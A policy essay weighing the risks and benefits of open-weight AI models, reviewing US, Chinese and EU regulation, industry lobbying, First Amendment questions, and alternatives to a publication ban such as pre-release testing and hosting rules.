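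The 2024 verdict on hacking is out of date. Kapoor and colleagues had assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders wouldn't change dramatically as models improved. Open-weight models can now turn published security fixes into working attacks and carry out long attacks on simulated company networks, which web search and older hacking tools can't do. Some closed models can, but the companies that run them can watch for misuse and ban users. The added risk now looks substantial, at least for the first open-weight model to reach a new level of ability. Defenders also benefit, as Hugging Face did, but nobody has measured which side benefits more.

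Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave would-be biological attackers no significant advantage over using the internet, but those models were far weaker than today's. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in July 2026 that biology may favour attackers, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. A software company, by contrast, can often release a fix within days. Amodei's concern is still an argument, and he wants models tested to determine how dangerous each one is. But the difference in recovery time is a good reason to be stricter about biology than about hacking.

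### When small steps add up

Marginal risk becomes misleading when one developer after another uses it. In the example above, the first release raised the number of successful crimes from 10 to 12. The next developer compares its model with a baseline of 12 and adds two more. After ten such releases the number is 30, although each release added only two. Each developer can truthfully say that withholding its own model would have achieved little. OpenAI reasoned partly this way in 2025, when it counted gpt-oss's small advantage over existing open-weight models as a reason to publish it.

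A regulator can avoid the problem by also using a fixed comparison, such as what people could do with no open-weight models at all, or by setting a ceiling on the help that any published model may give. But once a developer abroad has published a model above the ceiling, blocking an equally capable American one gives up its benefits and protects almost nobody. The ceiling would therefore help only if several countries enforced it, and it would help most before anyone had published a model above it.

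Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their test doesn't weigh risks against benefits, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### How American policy has changed

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked the Commerce Department for a report on open-weight models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published it in July 2024. The report advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act, but not to restrict publication yet.

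One reason was that a badly drawn limit could miss harmful models. NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, the chapter on options, notes that people made sexual deepfakes and child abuse images with models far smaller than 10 billion weights, the order's threshold for powerful models. A limit on large models would not have covered them. Flux, an image model released two days after the report, has 12 billion weights. NTIA also warned that the risks would persist if other countries kept publishing models.

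In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to control weights that developers kept private. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which also set worldwide chip quotas, added the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations to the Commerce Control List as entry 4E091. BIS worried that a thief could copy the weights and instantly send them anywhere, so a company would have needed a licence to send them abroad, with exceptions for trusted recipients in allied countries. Foreign customers could still use the models over the internet.

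BIS exempted open-weight models and cited the NTIA report. A company would normally have needed a licence to store its newest model on a server in Mumbai, but it could have published the same file without one. The exemption was easier to defend because no developer had yet published a model above the threshold, and BIS judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed the risks for the time being.

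BIS never enforced the rule, and it removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster confirms. The June 2026 order to Anthropic showed that the government could still try to control a particular model by letter. The law is unsettled on whether using a hosted model counts as an export.

The White House has since concentrated on closed models. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day review of new models' hacking abilities before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the review would leave out open-weight models. The administration did not plan to publish the details, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) opposes a ban but objects to the exemption. The objection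 seems right, because a developer can correct or withdraw a closed model after release but can't do either with an open-weight model that people have downloaded.

Officials have been harsher towards Chinese developers. After Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July, the White House accused the company of copying American models through distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. Putting a Chinese developer on the Entity List could effectively stop American companies from using its models without a licence, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Amodei objected that such a restriction would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be among the American businesses that comply.

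Congress was considering two approaches in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. A separate bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Both could become law, in which case the government would promote American open-weight models but could also block unsafe ones.

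### What the companies want

More than 200 companies and organisations, including NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's July letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They accepted that developers lose control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that closed models can fail too, and that the US government should avoid "premature restrictions".

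Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that open models matter for America's freedom to innovate and help researchers examine and improve AI, including its safety and security. A day earlier, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, had asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

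Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and agreed with the letter about competition and customers' control. But he disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he asked for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

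All of these companies have money at stake. NVIDIA sells chips to whoever runs a model, while Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with free ones. Uren cites an anonymous source close to the administration who claims that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban every few months. Amodei says Anthropic has never asked for one.

### China and the European Union

Chinese policy could affect open-weight models more than American policy does, since Chinese companies publish the strongest ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Chinese officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models. The talks reportedly covered whether foreigners could download the weights, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026).

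That same month President Xi Jinping called for open source and openness, and also for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded that the government hadn't yet decided how to balance these goals. So far the releases have continued. Moonshot AI uploaded the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, a day early, and those of K3.1 Pro in November. China already requires a security assessment before a company offers a generative AI service to the public. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that more than 700 models had gone through the filing process by the end of 2025.

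The European Union doesn't ban publishing trained models. Its AI Act exempts developers of open models from some of the paperwork, unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess risks, test the model against attacks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The main training run of DeepSeek-V4-Pro used just under 10^25 FLOP, although later training stages may have pushed the total above that threshold.

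### Could the United States enforce a ban?

American export rules generally don't apply to technology and software that anyone can obtain freely. BIS followed this practice when it exempted open-weight models from 4E091. To control publication, BIS would have to treat making a file public as an export that needs permission, which is much closer to censorship than refusing a shipment of chips is.

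American courts have sometimes protected computer code as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, sued the government over export rules that required permission to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals court sided with him, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled, but other courts adopted similar reasoning. However, in 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against distributing a program for unlocking DVDs. It accepted that the program was speech but allowed the order because it was aimed at what the program did.

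In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, published in Lawfare, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that weights differ from source code, which programmers can read. Weights are billions of numbers that even an expert can't read, and their main purpose is to make a machine do something. Another Lawfare article argues instead that language models are built from human expression and have a strong claim to full First Amendment protection.

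Rozenshtein seems right that people don't read weights to learn one another's ideas, but no court has settled whether the First Amendment protects them. Even a weak claim to protection could delay a ban for years. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the law probably doesn't protect weights, yet they classify limits on open release as a prior restraint, which stops a publication in advance and makes courts especially suspicious. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building speech protections into any licensing system from the start. The Supreme Court's 1965 rules for film censors would be a reasonable model. They require a quick decision, put the burden of proof on the censor and guarantee prompt review by a court.

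Even if a ban survived in court, it would cover only developers within reach of American law. An American ban would have stopped Amazon's Ergo but left Kimi K3.1 Pro, a stronger Chinese model, online. Ergo trails the best closed models by nearly twice as long as Kimi K3.1 Pro does. Foreign developers also respond quickly to American restrictions. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic and advertised that customers anywhere could download it.

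### Alternatives to a ban

| Measure | What it could achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on publication | Stops new releases where a government can enforce it | Loses the benefits, while foreign models and old copies remain |
| Staged release | Gives outsiders time to find problems first | Ends in the same irreversible step |
| Testing before release | Blocks only the models that fail | Needs good tests and other countries' cooperation |
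| Liability | Makes companies pay for careless releases | Comes after the harm, and may not reach foreign developers |
| Hosting rules | Limits harmful add-ons and large-scale misuse | Doesn't reach private copies |

Moonshot AI staged the release of Kimi K3, offering the model online from 16 July and publishing the weights 11 days later. A government could require a longer wait. A three-month wait would roughly double the current lag of the best open-weight model, and software companies could use the hosted version during that time to find and fix flaws in their software.

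The evidence best supports testing, because tests can treat image, coding and biology models differently. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring all models, including Chinese open-weight ones, to pass safety tests before companies can sell them in the United States. This would give foreign developers a commercial reason to cooperate, although individuals could still download models that had failed. Amodei thinks that effective testing would have to be global, and that China might agree to testing for biological weapons risks because those weapons would endanger China too.

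Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open models would favour closed ones and leave leadership in open models to other countries. Setting the same pass mark for open and closed models could have that effect, since testers would have to assume that someone will remove an open model's safeguards. But this assumption reflects a real difference in risk, and most open-weight models are too weak to need the test.

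Liability works better for ordinary harms than for catastrophes, because no developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic. The EU's revised product liability law treats AI systems as products and their developers as manufacturers, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it. The United States has no equivalent federal law. Kapoor and colleagues note that nobody has clearly divided responsibility between the developer of an open model and the person who adapts it. A court would have to decide, for instance, how much blame for a deepfake belongs to the company that trained the general model.

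Hosting rules suit the largest models, because most users have to rent servers to run them. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) favours regulating the companies that provide access to models rather than controlling exports. A company that offers Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service knows which model it is running and could watch for attacks, as the developer of a closed model does, but a company that rents out bare servers knows much less. For image models that fit on a gaming card, the only host involved may be the website that supplied the download, so the rules have to take effect before the user has the file.
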